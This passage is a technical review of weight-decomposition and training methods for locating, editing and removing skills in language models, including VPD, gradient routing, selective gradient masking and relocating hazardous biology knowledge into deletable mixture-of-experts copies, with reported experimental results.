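VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^{\mathsf T}+\Delta,$$

where $V_c$ is what piece $c$ reads, $U_c$ is what it writes, and $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces fail to reproduce. At every token, each piece has a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing any part of the piece should leave the model's output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the whole piece has to stay. The method then tests these values by multiplying each piece by a mask

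$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le1.$$

A piece's strength can be anything from its importance up to 1, depending on $r_c$. For example, a piece with importance 0.2 can have any strength from 0.2 to 1, while a piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength. The leftover $\Delta$ has an importance of 0 by definition, so its strength can drop to 0 and the model should work without it.

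A separate transformer predicts how important each component is from the model's activations. Based on its published dimensions, this transformer has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues used it to decompose. The rule for when each component matters is therefore complex, even though the components themselves are simple.

Training adjusts the pieces and this predictor together to minimise

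$$\tfrac12 D_{\text{random}}+\tfrac12 D_{\text{worst}}+\frac1N\sum_c\Bigl[\beta_1n_c+\beta_2\,n_c\log_2(1+n_c)\Bigr]+\beta_3\,\overline{\Delta^2},\qquad n_c=\sum_{\text{tokens}}g_c^{\,p}.$$

Both $D$ terms are KL divergences between the original model's output and the output with masked weights. The values $r_c$ are random in $D_{\text{random}}$, while in $D_{\text{worst}}$ an optimiser adjusts them to make the divergence as large as it can. The last term keeps the leftover small.

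The terms in $n_c$ push the importances down, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so that $n_c$ comes closer to a count of the tokens at which the piece has any importance. The logarithm makes the penalty for one piece that matters at eight tokens ($8\log_2 9\approx25$) larger than the total penalty for two pieces that matter at four tokens each ($2\times4\log_2 5\approx19$). Without it, the two penalties would be equal. The logarithm therefore favours splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen such a piece, which did one job for positive readings and another for negative ones.

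### Why every combination has to be removable

Switching off all the unneeded pieces at once and checking that the output stays the same is too weak a test, because a made-up split can pass it. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, and someone splits it into 2, 2 and −2, declaring that positive inputs need only the first piece, negative inputs need only the second, and no input needs the third. The pieces add up to the right weight, and on every input the one needed piece gives the right output by itself. The same trick would work with a separate piece for every input.

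On a positive input, the second and third pieces cancel. Removing both is harmless, but removing only the −2 leaves a weight of 4, and removing only the second piece leaves a weight of 0. In VPD's terms, the masked weight is $2+2r_2-2r_3$. Its average is 2 when the values of $r$ are random, so random removals understate the problem, while a worst-case search drives it to 0 or 4. Under the stricter rule, all three pieces would have to count as important on every input, so a single piece of 2 becomes the simpler description.

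Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general form of this trick as a giant lookup table, with one invented component per training example and a final component that makes the total correct. The table would reconstruct every output but contain no information about how the network works. Their rule also means that if one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

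Ordinary circuit searches don't require the circuits they find to meet this standard. In the XOR network of Hadad and colleagues, none of the three rival circuits would meet it, because each one gives wrong answers when a particular unit outside it is switched back on.

The rule should also stop a decomposition from splitting one mechanism into ever narrower pieces as more become available. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving VPD half, twice and four times the usual number of pieces. VPD used about the same number each time, whereas transcoders used more features when given more.

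### A language model in 9,972 pieces

In their main experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They split 24 of its matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 were live, meaning that their average importance exceeded one in a million. On average, 205 of the live pieces (about 2%) had nonzero importance at any one token.

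The original model has a loss of 2.71. The table shows how much worse its predictions become without the leftover and with different masks. For each result, the last column gives the share of its training computation the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
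| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the needed components on, the model's loss is 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the full model. The full model had already reached 2.94 after an eighth of its training, so the reduced model is missing most of what was learned after that point.

The decomposition also fails when the search for harmful masks runs long enough. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. At the last two values, the output is unrelated to the original model's, even though the search could weaken only components that the method had classed as unneeded.

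Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal. With superposition, idle parts of a network add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, like the interference among virtual weights. If 1,000 idle pieces each shift a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down, the total is zero. A search that removes only the 500 downward ones raises the score by 5. When they evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch, to stop it from exploiting the noise on a single text. They are unsure how much robustness is enough, and suggest that it depends on which removals a researcher is likely to perform.

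The decomposition isn't unique either. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it from other random seeds and matched each piece to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions the pieces write and 0.52 for the directions they read. A value of 1 would mean identical directions, and untrained pieces scored about 0.13. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, at 0.81. The researchers are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

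In a comparison on the MLP layers, VPD at first lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active units. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders to match the model's final output, as VPD does. But those transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some that were trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 0.2 when given those activations and by about 3 when given each other's output. VPD raised it by 0.3 to 0.4 in either case.

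Because the method doesn't assume units in advance, it can find pieces of the attention layers that span several heads. Most of the pieces it finds there do so, and many still have an identifiable function. For example, one query piece in the second layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "are". It works with a key piece that responds to "it", so that the verb attends back to the pronoun. The interaction is strongest in one head but also occurs in another, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of it.

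### Predicting "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the pieces and learned new importances that only had to preserve this prediction. This left 150 pieces when they used a worst-case search and six when they didn't.

The six pieces form two paths:

1. Two pieces in the first MLP layer pick up that "princess" is female. In the last attention layer, one piece reads this information and another writes it at "lost". The head attends to the previous token here whatever the words are, so this path supplies the gender and the attention is routine.
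2. Two pieces in the third MLP layer respond to "lost" as a verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

Deleting the last piece of the first path from the whole model changes its top prediction to "his". The six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost". The same procedure gave another six-piece circuit for "The prince lost", and that circuit predicted "his" when the researchers ran it on the princess sentence. They suggest that the male pronoun may be the default unless something contradicts it.

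The six pieces are far from the whole computation. The table shows the probability of "her" when the remaining pieces are set to their learned importances (mostly off), to random strengths, or to the strengths that do the most damage.

| Circuit | At learned importances | Random strengths | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

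Both circuits do better than the whole model when the other pieces are mostly off. As in Drori's nonsense task, a good score after pruning doesn't mean that the whole model works the way the circuit does. The six pieces raise the probability of "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words, so the prediction fails once those parts are turned back on. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 pieces. They also note that their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another, but not the function that connects them.

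A second example can be checked against the whole model, which completes "< u , v" with ">" at a probability of 0.547. Deleting the second attention layer's output pieces at "v" from the model cuts the probability to 0.015, so these pieces matter. Yet deleting them from the pruned circuit, with everything else off, leaves the probability at about 1. The circuit's result is close to the model's only with worst-case masks, which give 0.021. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the published work that finds circuits with learned masks.

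### A hand edit

Since each piece has a separate reading and writing direction, someone can change what it does without training. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted every emoticon to become a surprised face, so that the model would follow a colon with "o". The colon has many other uses, so a rule for the token alone would not work. But six pieces in the third MLP layer are active almost only at the first character of an emoticon. They took one of them and replaced the direction it writes:

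$$W_{\text{new}}=W+(U_{\text{new}}-U)\,V^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here $U_{\text{new}}$ is the direction that raises the score of "o", with its sign and strength adjusted to the piece's usual activation. The edit worked but had some effect on other text. Unlike a ROME edit, it did not require computing a key, because the reading direction was already part of the decomposition.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which learn a low-rank change to the same matrix from examples. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit. They chose the task because the model had a few components devoted to emoticons. The result therefore shows that such an edit is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it would be.

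### Decomposing only what a dataset uses

Decomposing a whole model is expensive, and most of the pieces have nothing to do with any one question. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, published a cheaper version in July 2026. It splits out only what a chosen set of target texts uses, and leaves the rest of each matrix in one catch-all piece:

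$$W'=\sum_i m_i\,U_iV_i^{\mathsf T}+m_\Delta\Bigl(W-\sum_i U_iV_i^{\mathsf T}\Bigr).$$

On target texts, the worst-case search can weaken or remove the catch-all piece, so the small pieces have to work without it. On other texts, which are sampled from the model's ordinary training data, the catch-all piece stays fully on. The method penalises the small pieces for being important on either kind of text, so anything needed only for the other texts moves into the catch-all piece.

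The 2×2 matrix shows why the other texts are necessary. Suppose the target inputs are all multiples of (1, 1). The correct piece, which reads $x_1+x_2$, gives the right output on them, but so does a piece that reads only $x_1$ and writes four times its value to both outputs, so the target data cannot distinguish the two. On the input (1, −1), however, deleting the correct piece leaves the output at (2, −2), while deleting the other piece changes it to (−2, −6).

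Vigouroux and Sharkey first decomposed the 67-million-weight model for just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always continue with "np" and "pd". This gave 77 pieces. When they decomposed the model for each prompt separately, 69 of the 77 pieces had a close match in the new decompositions: 18 only in the first prompt's, 19 only in the second's, and 32 in both. Those results are fairly consistent, but the same two prompts activate 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition. Pieces that are always active together in the target data can merge into one, so the choice of data determines how finely the method divides the model.

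#### A model that only knows CSS

For a larger target, Vigouroux and Sharkey used CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The decomposition found 1,638 components. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and reproduced the model's output on CSS at least as accurately. They then ran a model made of only those components. Its predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language the divergence was 2 or more, and the model tended to repeat one token, such as "the" in English or "count" in Python.

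The pieces are therefore roughly sufficient for CSS. Removing CSS from the model is harder, because many of the 1,638 pieces are also used for other languages, and deleting them all would damage those too. The researchers instead looked for pieces that are often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. Some were very specific, such as one for indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting such a piece made predictions worse on CSS and left other languages unchanged, so individual pieces can be separable even though the behaviour as a whole is not.

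#### Swapping "np" and "pd"

The most precise edits were in a model with 12 layers and 85 million weights, not counting its token vectors. For the two import prompts, the method found 248 pieces, some of which mattered only for "np", some only for "pd" and some for both. Deleting the pieces specific to one prompt removed that prompt's completion, while predictions on general text hardly changed (a KL divergence below 0.01).

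Vigouroux and Sharkey also ran the decomposition without the other texts or the catch-all piece. This version reproduced the two completions, but deleting any of its pieces severely harmed the model's performance on unrelated text. Reproducing the target behaviour is evidently a poor test of whether the pieces are safe to delete.

The researchers then tried to rewire the model using two pairs of pieces, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer. Each pair had one piece for "np" and one for "pd". They swapped the writing directions within each pair and rescaled them, but left the reading directions unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside longer programs. On most other tokens the divergence stayed below 0.1, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. Training had not rewarded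 pieces for still working after such a swap, so this is better evidence than deletion that they do what they seem to do. The researchers tried the swap only on these two pairs.

They warn that short memorised sequences are an easy case, and that removing knowledge about the world will probably take more work. A model may also have two mechanisms for the same job. The penalty on importance then favours keeping one, and the other ends up in the catch-all piece, where it could still perform the behaviour after someone deletes the first.

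One test for hidden backups compares the effect of deleting a piece from the whole model with that of deleting it from the small pieces alone. A piece that matters only in the second case probably has a backup. In an artificial network that had learned to copy its input in two separate ways, the decomposition missed many of the redundant pieces. The test found no sign of hidden backups for the import prompts, but some for CSS. It can assess only a small fraction of the pieces, so it cannot rule out other backups.

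### Larger models

The models decomposed so far are tiny by current standards. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai argue that VPD scales badly because its training signal for a matrix comes partly from changes in the model's final output, many layers later. Their activation-supported version trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output. It also ties each piece to one feature of the residual stream, similar to those in a sparse autoencoder, and switches the piece on only when that feature is present.

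They tested it on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 8B. They gave a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On the Gemma matrix, it was right 62% of the time for the new method and 20% for VPD, which is no better than guessing. VPD's pieces were also much more redundant. The sets of tokens on which two pieces were active had an average overlap of 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for the new method. Adding the new training signal to VPD improved it, but not to the level of the new method. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, so part of the gap may come from its settings.

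The researchers left VPD's tests of partial and worst-case removal out of the new method after finding that they had mixed or negative effects. Omitting the tests makes the method practical for a matrix in a model with 8 billion weights, but it also removes the protection against pieces that cancel each other out. Coherent examples are evidence that a piece has a describable role, but they don't rule out an invented split like 2, 2 and −2, because each invented piece could also be active on a coherent set of inputs.

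## Training a network to keep a skill in chosen weights

Splitting a matrix into pieces gives a researcher better units to delete, but leaves the network as ordinary training produced it. A developer who controls the training can instead try to push a skill into particular weights, so that it is easy to keep or remove. Michaud and colleagues wanted to keep one skill of a broad network and discard the rest. Their experiments with an artificial puzzle show that the simpler approach, training a small network on that skill alone, can fail.

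### A parity puzzle with two families of skills

Each input is a row of control bits followed by a row of task bits. Every control bit has its own set of task bits, and the control bits that are on select the sets that count. The answer is 1 if the selected task bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three control bits with three task bits each, and the task bits are 101 100 111:

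| Control bits | Selected task bits | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 101 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 111 | 101 100 111 | 6 | 0 |

Combinations of skills are hard to learn directly. In a version of the puzzle with four control bits and four task bits for each control bit, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit combination when the training data also included the four single skills. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combination learned it, even after two billion examples. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and don't know how common such strong effects are in real tasks.

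For the pruning experiment, they trained networks on two families of skills. Family A consisted of three single skills and their combination, and family B of three others and theirs. They then tried to keep A's combination and remove B's. Each hidden neuron $g$ received an ablation score

$$s_g=\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta)-L(\theta_g^*)\right]\right|,$$

where $L$ is the loss on examples of A's combination, $\theta$ is the trained weights, and $\theta_g^*$ is the same weights after deleting the neuron. They deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first, then trained the rest on A's combination for 1,000 steps. That is too few to learn the combination from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the mechanism had survived.

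Even when they pruned as much as A's combination could survive, a little training often restored some of B's. In other networks, B's combination was permanently lost. The outcome varied with the random seed and the network's width, so whether the two combinations could be separated depended partly on chance in training. Some neurons also had high scores for skills in both families.

### The group lasso

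To make the networks easier to prune, Michaud and colleagues trained them further on A's combination with a penalty called the group lasso:

$$\text{loss}+\lambda\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}.$$

Each group $g$ contains the weights of one neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Four weights of 1 have a penalty of $\sqrt4=2$ if they all belong to one neuron, but $1+1+1+1=4$ if they belong to four different neurons. The penalty therefore favours concentrating a skill in few neurons. It also shrinks weights that are useful only for family B, because they don't reduce the loss on A.

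After 10,000 steps of this training, A's combination survived much heavier pruning, and the researchers could no longer recover B's at any level of pruning. Training on A alone for that long might have weakened B even without the penalty, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

They then compared pruning with distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one's output probabilities. The first task was to recognise only the even digits, and the starting network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons. Pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch to reach 97% accuracy at a given network size. It could also reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods could not do consistently. The group lasso was very sensitive to its settings.

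When the goal was a language model that only had to predict Python code, pruning and retraining a Llama model with 1 billion weights took less data than distillation. Plain pruning followed by retraining also seemed more efficient than the group lasso. But after enough retraining, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting the parts with the lowest scores. When one pruned model had recovered the original loss of about 1.3 nats, its randomly pruned counterpart had a loss of 1.301.

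Michaud and colleagues see this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons. Inaccurate scores may partly explain the result. They had to estimate the scores from gradients, and on a logarithmic scale the estimates had a correlation with the measured effect of deletion of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual-stream dimensions. They also did not test what else the pruned models could still do, so the results are about making a model smaller and provide little evidence about removing skills.

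### Gradient routing

Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights behind harmful responses in models that had been trained in the ordinary way. Gao and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero, but did not choose which weights would serve which skill. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced a method of the same name, in which the developer makes that choice before training starts.

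Ordinary training computes slopes backwards, from the loss through each layer to the weights. Gradient routing multiplies each step of this calculation by a number $\alpha$ that depends on the training example:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Here $v$ is a quantity inside the network, and the sum runs over the quantities $u$ computed directly from it. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an $\alpha$ to 0 stops the example's gradient from passing back through that connection. The $\alpha$ values affect only the backward calculation, so they don't change the network's output on the example.

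In a first test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16, and added a penalty on large values. A fresh decoder trained on only the second half could reconstruct 5–9, but produced nearly the same blur for every image of 0–4. This separation does not happen automatically, since a network trained on only five of the digits also reconstructs the other five well.

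Labels can be narrower than the skill they localise. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They use the term "absorption" for this effect, in which some examples make a region specialise and related examples without labels then tend to use and update the same region.

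The researchers also used the method to remove the subject of forests and trees from a small model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons, routed selected tokens from stories about that subject to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of those stories were labelled, this removed the subject better than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data (data filtering). However, one of the researchers said in a comment on the post *Gradient Routing* that applying the method this way hurt performance a lot, and that masking the gradients of parameters instead of activations could do much better.

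### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed that version. In every layer they reserve one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons for the subject they want to remove. All other weights are general weights. Each piece of training text falls into one of three classes:

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
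|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Uses all weights | Discards the gradients of the general weights | Reserved |
| Labelled as other text | Sets the reserved weights to zero | Ordinary | General |
| Unlabelled | Uses all weights | Ordinary | All |

After training, the reserved weights are permanently set to zero. They are also temporarily set to zero while the network trains on some of the other text, so the general weights learn to work without them.

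Masking the gradient at an activation can reverse the direction in which an earlier weight is trained. Suppose an earlier reserved weight produces a value $z$. A general neuron computes $r=2z$, a reserved neuron computes $f=z$, and the output is $y=f-r=-z$. The true slope of $y$ with respect to $z$ is therefore −1. The 2024 method masks the gradient at $r$, so the earlier weight receives only the slope through $f$, which is +1, and training moves it in the wrong direction.

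Blocking the gradient at $r$ also leaves some general weights unprotected. The slope for the weight that carries $r$ to the output equals $r$, which is 2. Its calculation does not pass through the blocked point, so text on the target subject can still change that weight. Selective gradient masking first computes every slope correctly, then discards those of all the general weights. The earlier reserved weight gets the correct slope of −1, and the general weight stays fixed.

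### Removing biology

The main experiment trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues compared the method with a weak filter that left out biology articles and a strict filter that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

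They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% less computation. Ideally, the penalty is high on biology and low on everything else. To test how robust the removal of biology knowledge was, they fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything.

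| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the filtered models were trained on more general text with the saved computation. RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on the target subject. Further training on biology text undid its effect in only 50 steps, or about 13 million tokens, compared with 92 million for selective gradient masking.

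A model that is worse at everything might also relearn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked for this effect by fine-tuning filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss matched the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long as the weakly filtered one to reach the target. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge had probably been removed only superficially.

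However, the model had barely learned biology even before deletion. Its penalty on the subject was already 85%, so the 99% does not mean that the reserved weights held a full knowledge of biology. With more reserved neurons and fewer masked gradients, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. A developer who wants to offer the skill to some users and withhold it from others would need something closer to this second version.

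### What related text teaches the other weights

The most serious objection to reserving weights for a skill is that the network may also learn the skill from text without the right label. It can learn some biology from an article on medicine, and a great deal from an unlabelled article on biology. Either article can update the general weights, which remain after the reserved weights are deleted.

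Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the target. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked. In their largest model, which had 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, but smaller models leaked more. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because an unlabelled story trains the model like any other.

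The gradients give some support to absorption as the explanation. With all masking turned off in a trained model, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than English text did. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so size alone doesn't explain why so little leaked. The directions of the updates may matter more.

Masking made the model worse in this setting too. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was only about as good as that of a filtered model that was 80% of the way through training. A second language is also a favourable case for masking, since English stories teach very little Spanish vocabulary.

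Biology is harder to isolate. The masked model was trained on medicine and chemistry articles but ended up worse at biology than the strictly filtered model, which was trained on neither. This suggests that the reserved weights absorbed much of the biology in those articles. They may also have absorbed knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, which would help explain why the penalty on related sciences was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter.

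In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested missing labels on more realistic subjects. They added four small modules to every MLP layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, and in their main experiment it also updated the shared weights half the time. Deleting a module should then leave a model without knowledge of that subject, so one training run can replace the five that filtering would need.

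When every text had a label, modular models of 50 million to 5 billion weights performed similarly to filtered ones. A simpler approach gave similar results by training the shared model without the four subjects and then adding a LoRA adapter for each. When half of the training data had no labels, the modular model was still as good at the removed subjects after deletion as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The figure was 85% for both filtering and adapters.

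Much of what it takes to predict a virology paper is ordinary English, so a score of 60% can overstate how much virology a model still knows. In an experiment on children's stories with complete labels, a filtered model that had never seen one of the topics still reached 65%, and the modular model reached 61% after deletion. It is therefore better to compare a model after deletion with one that never learned the subject than with a score of zero. Roland and colleagues accept that if a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly.

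### Memorised passages

Forcing all learning of memorised text into reserved neurons can be too strict. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) repeated 100 children's stories 128 times each in the training data and masked gradients so that these stories updated only one group of MLP neurons. All other stories updated only the remaining neurons.

The model learned more slowly and generalised worse, because the general neurons could no longer learn ordinary English from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation neurons also damaged its predictions on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. Both groups had been active in every forward pass, so the general neurons had adapted to the memorisation neurons' output. Selective gradient masking guards against this adaptation by switching off the reserved weights during some of the training.

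Ghosal and colleagues instead let 70% of the neurons learn from everything. The other 30% form a pool of memorisation sinks. Each story has an identifier that switches on a particular 30% of the pool every time the story appears. Stories can share neurons and still have different sets, since even a pool of ten neurons contains 120 sets of three.

The method relies on forgetting. Between two appearances of a story, the shared neurons learn from many other stories, which tend to overwrite its exact wording but reinforce the grammar that all the stories share. A given sink neuron is switched off for most of those other stories, so the wording can build up there. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool of sink neurons.

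In the small experiment, deletion raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. Predictions on new stories were about as good as after ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deletion closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, but a good deal of memorisation remained in the shared neurons. The method also needs consistent identifiers. It still worked when the identifier was wrong 10% of the time, but much less well at 50%.

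### Moving knowledge into removable experts

All of these methods have to start before the model learns the skill. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to relocate hazardous knowledge in models that had already finished their main training. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few of a layer's many small MLPs, called experts, for each token:

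$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{chosen}}g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the share that the router gives it. Qwen3.5, one of the three models, has 256 such experts per layer and uses eight for each token. An expert is a convenient unit to remove, because the router can simply choose others. The method has four steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most often in comparison with ordinary text. Add a copy of each, and weaken the originals by multiplying them by a number between 0.3 and 0.7.
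2. Train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and ordinary text to the original experts. Hazardous text may not update the original experts, and ordinary text may not use the copies.
3. Delete the copies.
4. Apply a light version of RMU to the remaining experts.

In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology in Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues kept the copies fixed during the second step and trained only the router and the original experts. No knowledge moved into the copies during this step, because they already had it and their weights didn't change.

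The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where random guessing scores 25%. Fine-tuning means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, none from the life sciences.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
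| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU and fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| As above, but with the copies back in during fine-tuning | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Deleting only the copies leaves most of the knowledge in place, so the objection about knowledge outside the reserved weights holds here. But the choice of experts matters. In Intern-S2, deleting the copies left accuracy at 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%.

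In Qwen3.5, the knowledge was redundant. Before RMU, deleting the copies lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 62.9%. After RMU had damaged the knowledge in the other experts, accuracy was 80.8% with the copies put back and 32.4% with them deleted. The copies were therefore enough to restore nearly all of the score, but the model depended heavily on them only after RMU.

General ability fell somewhat. In Qwen3.5, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, dropped from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, biology and health made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop, so the method removed related knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge.

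The best results after fine-tuning come from putting the copies back first, so that they absorb most of what the model relearns about the subject, and deleting them again at the end. Only the developer can do this. Someone who downloads the public model has to fine-tune it without the copies, so for Qwen3.5 they should expect something closer to the rise from 32.4% to 63.0% than the rise to 42.8%. Fine-tuning on biology texts would probably restore more.
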